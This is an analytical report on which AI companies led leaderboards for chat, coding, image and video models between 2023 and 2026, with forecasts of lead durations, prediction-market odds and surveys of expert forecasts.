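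A year later, Google leads in chat, Anthropic in coding and OpenAI in images, while video has no clear leader. Most of this history comes from dated copies of Arena's rankings. These miss any lead that began and ended between two copies, so any count of lead changes is a minimum.

### Chat

*Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), by the Japanese bank MUFG, lists Arena's top chat models each July. GPT-4 was first in 2023, GPT-4o in 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The yearly lists miss Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which passed GPT-4 in late March 2024 and ended a lead OpenAI had held since May 2023. OpenAI had regained first place by July.

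Google was also first at the start of 2026, when BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro 1,489 points, 12 more than xAI's Grok 4.1. Arena added Claude Opus 4.6 on 6 February. The model led in February and March, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026), and was still first on 8 April in MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026).

Anthropic then led until about the end of September, nearly eight months in all, but always by a small margin. In March, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) showed four companies within 25 points of one another: Anthropic on 1,503, xAI on 1,495, Google on 1,494 and OpenAI on 1,481. With an 8-point lead, Anthropic would win about 51 of every 100 votes against xAI. In early September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was only six points behind Fable 5, according to Arena.

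Google probably took the lead back on 30 September, when Arena added Gemini 4 Argon. On 22 November, Arena (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 1,527, followed by Argon with 1,520. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder each scored 1,512, and Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 1,507.

Anthropic's best chat score has risen by only 4 points since March, while Google's has risen by 33. Opus 4.6, released in February, scores one point higher than the much newer Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 is far better at coding, so Anthropic's recent progress seems to have been in work that Arena's chat users rarely ask for.

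OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen, a year after Altman told staff he wanted to top this ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra had been out for five days, but GPT-6 Astra had been on the list since 11 September. OpenAI also led ECI for most of the first half of 2026, while it ranked only fourth among companies in Arena's chat ranking. Part of the difference comes from what Arena users vote for. Codesota's *Model arena, by the numbers* (2026) warns that users reward confident prose, formatting and length, so a model can win on Arena and still fail graded tests.

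### Coding

Anthropic has led in coding for longer than any current leader has led in another modality. In Arena's web development ranking, two models build a web page from the same request and the user votes for the better page. In December 2024, when the ranking was new, the programmer Simon Willison recorded scores of 1,213 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1,017 for Google's best model. With that gap, voters would choose Claude over Google's model about three times out of four.

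Other labs have led since, including Google with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) shows Anthropic back in first place on 9 January, and later copies show how far ahead it was:

| Date | Anthropic's best score | Closest rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,213 | Google, 1,017 | 196 |
| 9 January 2026 | 1,511 | OpenAI, 1,481 | 30 |
| 12 February 2026 | 1,567 | OpenAI, 1,473 | 94 |
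| 5 June 2026 | 1,567 | Alibaba, 1,537 | 30 |
| 19 June 2026 | 1,654 | Zhipu AI, 1,593 | 61 |

Arena rebuilt the ranking in November 2025, so only the gaps between scores can be compared over time. Anthropic's lead widened to 94 points in Arena's February ranking, just after Opus 4.6 arrived, and shrank to 30 by 5 June. Fable 5 widened it again two weeks later. The June rivals are the best of the cheaper models, so a rival as expensive as Anthropic's could have been closer. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 still did impressively in Arena's figures for an open-weight model that cost less than a tenth as much per token as Fable 5.

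Arena has since added a different measure, the *Coding Index* (2026), which draws on about a million sessions of people using AI agents on their own projects. It combines how often the agent completes the task, how often users praise it or complain, how well it responds to correction, and how reliably it uses the command line. On 22 November Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 1,487, followed by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with 1,380, its Sonnet 5.5 with 1,329, and Gemini 4 Neon with 1,327. OpenAI's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 1,313.

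Fable 5.2 leads by 107 points, but on task completion alone it scores 1,338, slightly behind Sonnet 5.5 with 1,346, so its lead must come from the other signals. Arena changed how it calculates two of them, the response to correction and the command-line score, on 30 September and 12 October, and said that the October change had moved many models. Another change could shrink or widen Fable 5.2's lead.

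Anthropic's lead is also expensive. The median coding task costs $33.11 with Fable 5.2 and takes an hour. Anyone with a smaller budget gets a different answer to the question of who leads:

| Budget per task | Best model | Index | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | GPT-6.1 Terra, medium effort | 1,190 | $0.22 |
| $1 | GPT-6.1 Sol, medium effort | 1,232 | $0.80 |
| $2 | GPT-6.1 Terra, maximum effort | 1,275 | $1.65 |
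| $5 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,327 | $4.55 |
| $10 | Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 1,380 | $8.60 |
| No limit | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 1,487 | $33.11 |

OpenAI leads at all three budgets up to $2, Google at $5, and Anthropic above that. Neon's score is still preliminary. The next-best model at that price, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at high effort, is 12 points behind.

### Images

The lead in image rankings has changed far more often. Midjourney, which made its name selling only image generation, was ahead in early 2024. *Image Generators in the Arena* reports that Midjourney v6 beat more than a dozen other models when Artificial Analysis opened a ranking of image generators.

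Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* now lists over 160 models with their release months, and rates old and new ones on the same scale. The best model available in any month is therefore the highest-rated one released by then. Calculated this way from the ratings of about September 2026, the sequence is:

| From | Best model | Company | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Midjourney v6 | Midjourney | 874 |
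| August 2024 | FLUX.1 [pro] | Black Forest Labs | 890 |
| November 2024 | FLUX1.1 [pro] Ultra | Black Forest Labs | 893 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Google | 915 |
| April 2025 | GPT Image 1 | OpenAI | 1,010 |
| September 2025 | Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 1,028 |
| November 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | Google | 1,100 |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI | 1,105 |
| February 2026 | Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1,124 |
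| April 2026 | GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 1,171 |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1,195 |

The lead changed companies eight times in under three years. Some of the gaps between leaders are within the margin of error, such as the 5 points between Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5.

OpenAI made the largest jump, 95 points, in April 2025 with GPT Image 1, the developer version of the image generator it had built into GPT-4o that March. ChatGPT users filled social media with their photos redrawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and OpenAI had to limit how many images people could make.

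#### Nano Banana

Google's answer, Nano Banana, appeared on Arena without its maker's name on 12 August 2025, and Google said two weeks later that the model was its own. Arena's *March 2026* says it quickly became the most-voted model in the site's history. So many people came to Arena to make images that they typed image requests into chats meant for other models, and Arena had to filter votes from those chats out of its vision and text rankings. Nano Banana probably contributed to the Gemini app's rapid growth that autumn.

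Nano Banana is missing from the table because Artificial Analysis rates it at only 986 for generating images from text, below GPT Image 1. People liked it mainly for editing existing photos. Arena ranks editing separately, but too few dated copies of that ranking exist to show who led when.

Its successors took first place but rarely kept it long. On 12 December 2025, Google was first in LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) with 1,236 points. Four days later, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 entered with 1,264, according to the next copy of the leaderboard. OpenAI still led by 11 points in February, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). In March, Google was first again with Nano Banana 2.

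OpenAI has led the image ranking since Arena added GPT Image 2 on 21 April. By July GPT Image 2 had 1,386 points, while Google's new Nano Banana 2 Lite had 1,250 and the older Nano Banana Pro 1,245, according to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update with Video API*. On 29 November OpenAI models held the top three places in the ranking's art category. Google's newest model, Nano Banana 2.1, was thirteenth, 148 points behind the leader, which means voters would prefer OpenAI's picture about 70% of the time.

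OpenAI's lead doesn't seem to come from more expensive images. Its leading model in the art ranking costs about 4 cents an image, while Nano Banana 2.1 costs 5. Open-weight models are further behind. The best of them, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 from September 2026, has 1,035 points on Artificial Analysis, about the same as ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 from a year earlier.

### Video

Google launched Veo 3, which generates sound together with the picture, in May 2025. OpenAI followed with Sora 2 in the autumn, and for several months the two companies were almost level on Arena. The table gives each company's best score:

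| Date | Google | OpenAI | ByteDance | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | 1,382 | 1,359 | — | — |
| 27 January 2026 | 1,370 | 1,370 | 1,261 | 1,266 |
| 6 March 2026 | 1,381 | 1,367 | 1,255 | 1,347 |
| 12 May 2026 | 1,372 | 1,368 | 1,457 | 1,435 |

Google's lead over its nearest rival was already within the margin of error in the November copy of LMArena (2025)'s video leaderboard, and the two were tied on Arena by January. Google was 14 points ahead in the March copy. Then ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse passed both companies. In the May copy, ByteDance was 202 points above its March score and 85 above Google, whose best score had barely changed since November.

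*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* attributes part of Seedance 2.0's appeal to its ability to produce dialogue and sound effects along with the pictures, and to generate several shots at once, which helps keep characters and scenes consistent between shots. ByteDance put the model into its video-editing app, CapCut, but around May or June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* recorded that neither Chinese model was yet on sale to developers.

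Chinese companies had repeatedly been at or near the top of Artificial Analysis's video rankings in the couple of years before these models, according to Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty*.

Google took the lead back with Gemini Omni Flash, which Arena added on 11 June. By July it had 1,527 points for generating video, although Seedance 2.0 still led in editing by 1,377 to 1,347. MiniMax, ByteDance, Google and Alibaba all had newer video models on Arena by early September, but no dated copy of its video ranking shows who led.

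In late summer, three models scored closely on Artificial Analysis' test of turning a still image into a video with sound, which relies on its own panel of voters. Its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* has Seedance 2.0 at 1,191 points, MiniMax's H3 at 1,184 and Gemini Omni Flash at 1,182. In a later edition, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, Gemini Omni Flash leads for silent video with 1,368 points, only 12 ahead of H3, an open-weight model. With sound, Google's newer Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 is fourth. Google therefore has the best claim to lead in silent video, while no lab has a clear claim in video with sound.

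#### What became of Sora

OpenAI wound down Sora while it was still competitive, so poor quality is unlikely to have been the reason. Sora 2 had tied with Google's best video model in January, weeks after Altman's code red paused OpenAI's work on video, and OpenAI was only 4 points behind Google in May.

Cost better explains why Sora lost ground to its rivals. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* lists Sora 2 Pro at $30 per minute of video, compared with $12 for Veo 3.1 and $4.20 for xAI's Grok Imagine. Sora also took more than seven minutes on average to produce a video, four times as long as Grok Imagine. The price of one minute of Sora 2 Pro video would buy 750,000 output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra. Prices are only a rough guide to a lab's costs, but Sacra's *Sora lost to Google and ByteDance* also argues that OpenAI earns more per chip from coding and business customers than from video.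 Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, cites distribution as well. By early 2026 Google had put Veo 3.1 into the Gemini app, its cloud service, the film-making tool Flow and Google Vids.

### Speech and interactive worlds

Arena has no ranking for speech, and there are too few dated results from elsewhere to trace who led when. Speech is hard to rank partly because it covers several skills. A program can grade transcription by comparing it with a correct text, but only listeners can judge how natural a voice sounds or how well a model keeps up a conversation. OpenAI was early to offer spoken conversation, adding it to ChatGPT in autumn 2023, but that doesn't show who is best now. The closest current ranking is for video with sound, where dialogue is only one part of what people vote on.

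Interactive worlds are scenes that a model generates while a person moves through them. Google DeepMind presented a well-known example, Genie 3, in August 2025. Arena doesn't rank these models either, so for now a company can lead only by announcing or releasing something first.

### Leaders at three dates

In Codesota's copy of the Arena rankings for March 2026, Anthropic led four categories (text, code, documents and search) and Google led the other three (vision, images and video). Google's lead in vision was within the margin of error, at 1,288 points to OpenAI's 1,278 in Arena's 13 March ranking. At least two of the seven categories have changed leaders since then.

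| Modality | 2024 | March 2026 | Latest in 2026 | Known changes of company | Longest known lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | OpenAI (July) | Anthropic | Google (22 November) | At least 5 | OpenAI, over 10 months (2023–24) |
| Coding | Anthropic (December) | Anthropic | Anthropic (22 November) | At least 2 | Anthropic, over 10 months so far |
| Image generation | Midjourney (early 2024) | Google | OpenAI (29 November, art only) | 8 | Midjourney, about 8 months |
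| Video generation | — | Google | Google (about July) | At least 2 | Google, at least 16 weeks |
| Speech | — | — | — | — | — |
| Interactive worlds | — | — | — | — | — |

The number of lead changes in images looks high partly because Artificial Analysis's release months leave no gaps, while the chat and coding figures rely on a few copies a year. The length of Anthropic's lead in coding also depends on the assumption that no rival overtook it between late June and late November. OpenAI has led in images for over seven months, so it may soon pass Midjourney's record.

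### Late entrants

Microsoft showed this year that a late start matters little in images. Its first image model joined Arena in October 2025. MAI-Image-2 entered fifth in March 2026, MAI-Image-2.5 entered third in May (Microsoft AI, *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena*, 2026), and MAI-Image-2.6 entered second in August (Microsoft AI, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*, 2026). On Artificial Analysis's scale, Microsoft gained 284 points in nine months. By late November, MAI-Image-2.7 was behind only OpenAI's models in the art ranking.

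Microsoft has had no comparable success in chat, where none of its models is in Arena's top fifteen. One likely reason is that image models need far less computing power than frontier language models, so a rich company can catch up quickly in images.

Meta was fifth in chat with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 but had no model in the top five a year later. Its Muse Spark 1.1 was fifth in July 2026, and Muse Wonder is now fourth. Meta entered image and video generation on 7 July 2026. Its image model, Muse Image, was seventh on Artificial Analysis's list around September, but it costs $10 per thousand pictures, while OpenAI's best costs about $211 at its highest setting. The lower price suits Meta because it wants to offer image generation free inside Instagram and WhatsApp.

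### Why some leads last

A large video archive probably helps a company make good video models, but it has not been enough to keep a company in the lead, and companies without one can catch up. People often attribute Google's strength in video to YouTube, and Google has acknowledged training on some of the site's videos. ByteDance, which built TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin, also fits this explanation. But Kuaishou runs one of China's biggest short-video apps, and in May its best Kling model was 236 points behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 on Arena. MiniMax has no video site of that size, yet its H3 came within 7 points of Seedance 2.0. OpenAI leads in images without owning a photo-sharing site.

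The number of competitors explains even less about how long a lead lasts. In March, Anthropic had three rivals within 22 points in chat, yet it stayed first for another six months. Google also had close rivals in video, and ByteDance overtook it within weeks. We have only a handful of long leads to compare, but so far leads in crowded fields have not reliably been short.

Computing costs explain which labs stay in a modality better than they explain which labs lead it. OpenAI gave up video, which is expensive to generate, but kept images, which cost a few cents each. Google and ByteDance can both fund video from their other businesses, but Google's best video score hardly changed for six months, while ByteDance gained 202 points in two months.

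Specialising has had mixed results. Midjourney's v7, from April 2025, scores only 4 points more than its v6 from sixteen months earlier, and OpenAI overtook Midjourney by more than 130 points. In May, Runway, which concentrates on video, was 222 points behind ByteDance. Investors still see room for such companies. a16z's *There Is No God Tier Video Model But There Is Something Better* argues that video models are becoming specialists, and that Veo 3, for example, is easier to control but weaker at humour. An overall Arena rating would hide such niches. But a16z invests in AI start-ups, and specialist companies would have to earn enough from their niches to fund their next models.

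Anthropic is the specialist lab that has kept its lead. It focuses on coding, which companies pay a lot for, and has no image or video generators using its chips. Some customers spend $33 on a single coding task. That revenue funds the next model, and customers' corrections help train it. The revenue and corrections probably explain its lasting lead more than any single model does.

OpenAI has since copied the strategy by closing Sora and concentrating on coding and business customers. The strategy has worked for cheaper tasks, where OpenAI now leads, but GPT-6.2 Astra is still 174 points behind Fable 5.2 on Arena's coding index.

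## Forecasting which firm will lead next

The simplest forecast of which firm will lead next is that the current leader will still be first. People who bet on AI rankings have so far done little better than this forecast.

### The leader's chance of staying

The median model stays first on ECI for about seven weeks. Suppose the hazard rate is constant, so the leader is equally likely to lose its place in any week. Half of all leaders are then gone after seven weeks, and the chance that today's leader has kept first place for *t* weeks is:

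P(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/7)

This is the same as a 9.4% chance of losing the lead each week. The formula gives a 0.67 probability of still leading after 4 weeks, 0.28 after 13 weeks and 0.08 after 26 weeks. It assumes a constant hazard, so how long a model has already led doesn't affect its chance of losing the lead.

A forecast about companies needs the median time a lab stays in the lead, which is 78 days (11.1 weeks), rather than the 7 weeks used above. If the chance of losing the lead is the same each week, this raises the probability that the current leader is still ahead to 0.78 after 4 weeks, 0.45 after 13 and 0.20 after 26. Labs had eight periods in the lead between GPT-4 losing it and Fable 5 taking it. Six of these (75%) lasted more than 4 weeks, three (38%) more than 13 and two (25%) more than 26. These shares are close to the forecast, but eight cases are too few to test it well.

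Launches also come in clusters. Suppose a leader has a 3% chance of losing its place in a quiet week and a 40% chance in a week when a rival releases a flagship. Over six quiet weeks and one launch week, its chance of keeping the lead is 0.97⁶ × 0.6, or 50%, so the median lead is still seven weeks. But a forecaster who knows that no rival will launch in the next four weeks should give the leader an 89% chance (0.97⁴) of keeping its place over that period, and one who knows that a single launch is due next week should give it 55% (0.97³ × 0.6). A leaked release date is useful mainly because it lets forecasters choose between these estimates.

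The hazard also depends on the ranking. On Arena's chat ranking, the company in first place at the end of the month changed only twice in the 14 steps from August 2025 to October 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). In images, the lead changed companies eight times in 33 months, and in coding it changed at least twice in 23. The same arithmetic gives these chances of an unbroken lead:

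| Ranking | Who stays first | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | The same model | 67% | 28% | 8% |
| ECI | The same lab | 78% | 45% | 20% |
| Images, Artificial Analysis | The same company | 80% | 48% | 23% |
| Chat, Arena | The same company | 87% | 63% | 40% |
| Coding, Arena | The same company | 92% | 77% | 59% |

The coding figures are probably too high, since a few dated copies of the ranking could easily miss a short change of leader.

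A company can also lose the lead and win it back. Either Anthropic or Google came first in chat in each of those 15 months. If whichever is behind has a one in seven chance of overtaking the other each month, today's leader has a 57% chance of being first six months from now, but a 40% chance of leading the whole time. Bets on the leader usually concern a single day, so the 57% figure is the relevant one.

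### Betting on the best model

Every month Polymarket lists a contract for each of a dozen or more companies, and the contract for the company with the best model at the end of the month pays $1. On Kalshi, buyers have to pick a specific model, such as Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Opus 5.5. Both sites define "best" as first place on Arena's text leaderboard.

The definition has several details that can decide who gets paid:

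- **Time of the check.** Kalshi looks at the leaderboard at 10 a.m. New York time on the last day of the month, and Polymarket looks at noon.
- **Rank.** Arena's rank counts how many models are better by more than the margin of error, so several models can share first place. The higher score then wins. The model with the highest score always shares first place, since nothing can be clearly better than it, so in practice the score decides.
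- **Ties.** Polymarket now compares unrounded scores and then uses the alphabetical order of company names. Kalshi prefers the model with more votes, then the one released earlier.
- **Style control.** Arena can adjust its scores for answers that win votes by being long or heavily formatted. Both sites use the scores without this adjustment.

Published versions of the same contract's rules can differ. Orrery's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* reproduces rules for June 2026 that use rank, then unrounded score. Accrue's page of the same title gives rules for the same contract that use score alone and settle ties alphabetically. If Anthropic had 1,500.2 points and Google 1,500.4, the first version would pay out on Google. The second would pay out on Anthropic if it were settled on the rounded scores on display, which would tie at 1,500.

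Polymarket has offered a separate bet with the leaderboard's style adjustment turned on. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* records one such contract for September 2025. On 24 November, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,539 points on the version of the leaderboard used for betting, compared with 1,527 on Arena's own copy two days earlier. The style setting probably explains the difference.

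Arena added Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but Polymarket's September contract still paid out on Anthropic. If Argon went straight to first place, Google missed winning the month by a few hours.

Kalshi's contracts are much harder to win because they name a model. Over 14 steps, the winning company changed twice, but the winning model changed at least five times. That implies a median stay in first place of roughly seven weeks at most, close to the figure for ECI. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi had listed came first, so every Yes contract lost. Even a trader who correctly predicted that Anthropic would lead in July had no winning contract to buy.

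#### Odds and outcomes

A Brier score measures how good a probability forecast was. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.2², or 0.04. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

Dated prices with a known result exist for two months. In each case the table gives the chance that the company then in front would be first at the end of the month, along with the forecast from the 78-day rule:

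| Date of price (2026) | Company in front | Days to check | Polymarket | 78-day rule | Polymarket's Brier score | Rule's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Anthropic | 40 | 75% | 70% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| 4 June | Anthropic | 26 | 79.7% | 79.4% | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| 15 June | Anthropic | 15 | 89.9% | 87.5% | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 13 October | Google | 18 | 70% | 85.2% | 0.090 | 0.022 |
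| Average | | | | | 0.051 | 0.042 |

The June prices in Orrery, Accrue and CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026) are very close to the rule's predictions. The rule uses only the date and a median from a different ranking, so traders seem to have considered little more than the passage of time.

The rule scores better on average because of October, but the sample is too small to mean much. The four prices cover only two outcomes, and the leader held on both times, so the forecast that was more confident in the leader was bound to score better. The rule also benefited from using the current leaderboard, which traders follow closely. Someone who had looked only at September's winner would have given Anthropic about an 80% chance in mid-October, when traders had already cut it to 23%.

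Over all 14 steps, a person who gave last month's winner the rule's 76% chance of winning again would have scored 0.131. A market is worth consulting only if it beats that score, which it can do only if its traders foresee the changes in February and October. They had a good chance of foreseeing both, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 4 Argon each joined the leaderboard weeks before that month's check.

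On November 24, DeFi Rate recorded market prices of 97.25% for Google to lead that month and 1.45% for Anthropic. The rule gives 95% with six days left. A price this high mostly reflects the leaderboard, where Google then held the top three places.

Prices are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. On 15 June, CryptoSlate's commentary put Anthropic at 86.8% and its price table put it at 89.9%, with only about $20,000 traded between the two readings. Total volume is a poor guide to how much thought goes into the prices. On 4 June, about 70% of the $8 million traded was in contracts on companies priced below 1%, such as Mistral and Baidu. Much of that was probably people buying No at 99 cents or more for a small, nearly certain profit.

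#### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Traders reportedly stopped backing OpenAI while the company was still presenting the model, and its odds of being first at the end of the month supposedly collapsed within the hour. The surviving trading records support the collapse but not its reported timing.

Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists the most successful traders and their average prices. One made $100,100 by buying No at 26.8 cents, a price that implied about a 73% chance for OpenAI. Others bought Yes for between 16 and 24 cents and made money even though Yes ended at zero, so they must have sold after the price rose. OpenAI's implied chance therefore went from below 20% to around 73% at some point, then fell to zero. The list doesn't include purchase times, so the fall could have happened during the presentation or over the following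 days.

Google won the August 2025 prediction market on which company had the best AI model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had released that spring. OpenAI led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) throughout August, both before and after it launched GPT-5, so people who bet that OpenAI had the most capable model were right by that measure but lost their money. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* shows that the contract was settled by Arena score with style control off, so GPT-5 had to win over casual voters on that setting. On launch day, Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here. Can it put OpenAI back on top?* (2025) left its question open until researchers had tested the model, which was wiser than putting OpenAI's chances at 73%.

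#### Year-end contracts

Markets have been less accurate over longer periods. When Kalshi opened a contract in November 2024 on which model would be best at the end of 2025, traders favoured ChatGPT, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. Grok rose to 35% for two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3. Gemini, the eventual winner, gained only slowly.

Prediction-market traders initially favoured Google to lead at the end of 2026. By 14 August they gave Claude a 66.2% chance, ChatGPT 14.5% and Grok 9.4%, according to Lance's *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). That left at most about 10% for everyone else, including Google, which took first place within seven weeks and still held it in late November.

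Traders' 66% for Claude was reasonable, since the two-company arithmetic for chat gives Anthropic 61% over the same period. But they were wrong to pick OpenAI as the most likely challenger, because it hadn't won a month on Polymarket for at least a year and Google had won six. ChatGPT's fame or Google's trouble that summer with the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro may have swayed them.

#### How much a price is worth

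Prediction markets generally have a good record. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied the 2024 American election, when critics dismissed the markets because most traders were young men. Kalshi's traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Even so, four large markets forecast the presidential race more accurately than three models built from opinion polls. The markets scored between 0.166 and 0.185 and the models between 0.241 and 0.252, where lower is better. Crane and Strumpf argue that a small group of frequent traders sets the price, and that these traders care about profit more than politics.

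A market with little money in it gives experts little reason to correct a bad price. In 24 contracts on seats in the House of Representatives, which together drew less than $250,000, Kalshi did worse than a poll-based model, scoring 0.241 against 0.192. This is relevant to AI because its contracts are drawing less money. Kalshi's contracts on the best AI model drew $96,867 in October 2026, down from $1.5 million in January. Polymarket's drew $4.2 million, about an eighth of their December 2025 total.

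A published price can also influence people who never trade. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that people can coordinate around a single public number whether or not it is accurate, and cites a finding that the most visible platform in 2024 was the least accurate. Crane and Strumpf's scores for Polymarket are better than that finding suggests, but the argument about influence doesn't depend on which is right.

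吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, a Taiwanese news report, takes Google's 70% in the October contract on the chat ranking as a sign of its strength in AI research. The same market had OpenAI below 1%, although OpenAI led in images that month and had just released hundreds of mathematical results. The report also mentions that Meta rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after launching Muse Wonder. That small rise is a fair measure of how little the launch changed traders' minds about the chat ranking, but not of how good the model is. That same week, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #190* that it was too early to know whether Muse Wonder or Argon lived up to its benchmarks.

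### What experts and the public expected

Forecasting which lab will lead requires predicting small differences between labs. Experts have more often forecast how capable AI as a whole will become, and their forecasts have mostly been too low.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events). The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google both reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* also covers three benchmarks on mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to what happened, and experts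 gave 24.6%.

These forecasters weren't pessimistic about all technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions settled so far, individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

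#### The monthly expert panel

The Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public regularly since mid-2025. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. The best model could handle 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened, and the three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

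Todd (2026), a member of the panel, reviews these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast of 23% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 was also above average, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

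Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he chose a rate midway between the fast trend and the old one. He also misread percentages. Because scores follow an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecast that starts at 2% and adds two points a year will be far too low after a few years.

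The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published what seems to be a solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and the critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

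#### The AI Digest surveys

People who follow AI closely have done better. The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast 2025, and 421 of them answered around the start of the year. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

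| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
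| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on who is asked. AI Digest's readers expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. More than half a year later, with the score already climbing, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 and was still among the optimists on the expert panel.

Readers gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for hacking, 30% for biological and chemical weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 readers would have scored by guessing 50% each time.

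Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which grew 4.8-fold in a year when many had assumed it would double or triple. Part of the error arose because the survey quoted a revenue figure that was already four months old. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who placed third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

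The surprises were mostly towards faster progress, except for public concern about AI, the SWE-bench score and perhaps Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an older analysis of Metaculus forecasts, which found that forecasters also underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated economic indicators. This suggests that they became sceptical of commercial claims shortly before those claims began to prove accurate.

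#### AI as the forecaster

Forecasters also underestimated how soon AI would match superforecasters. In February 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected this to happen in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems matched superforecasters on its own test.

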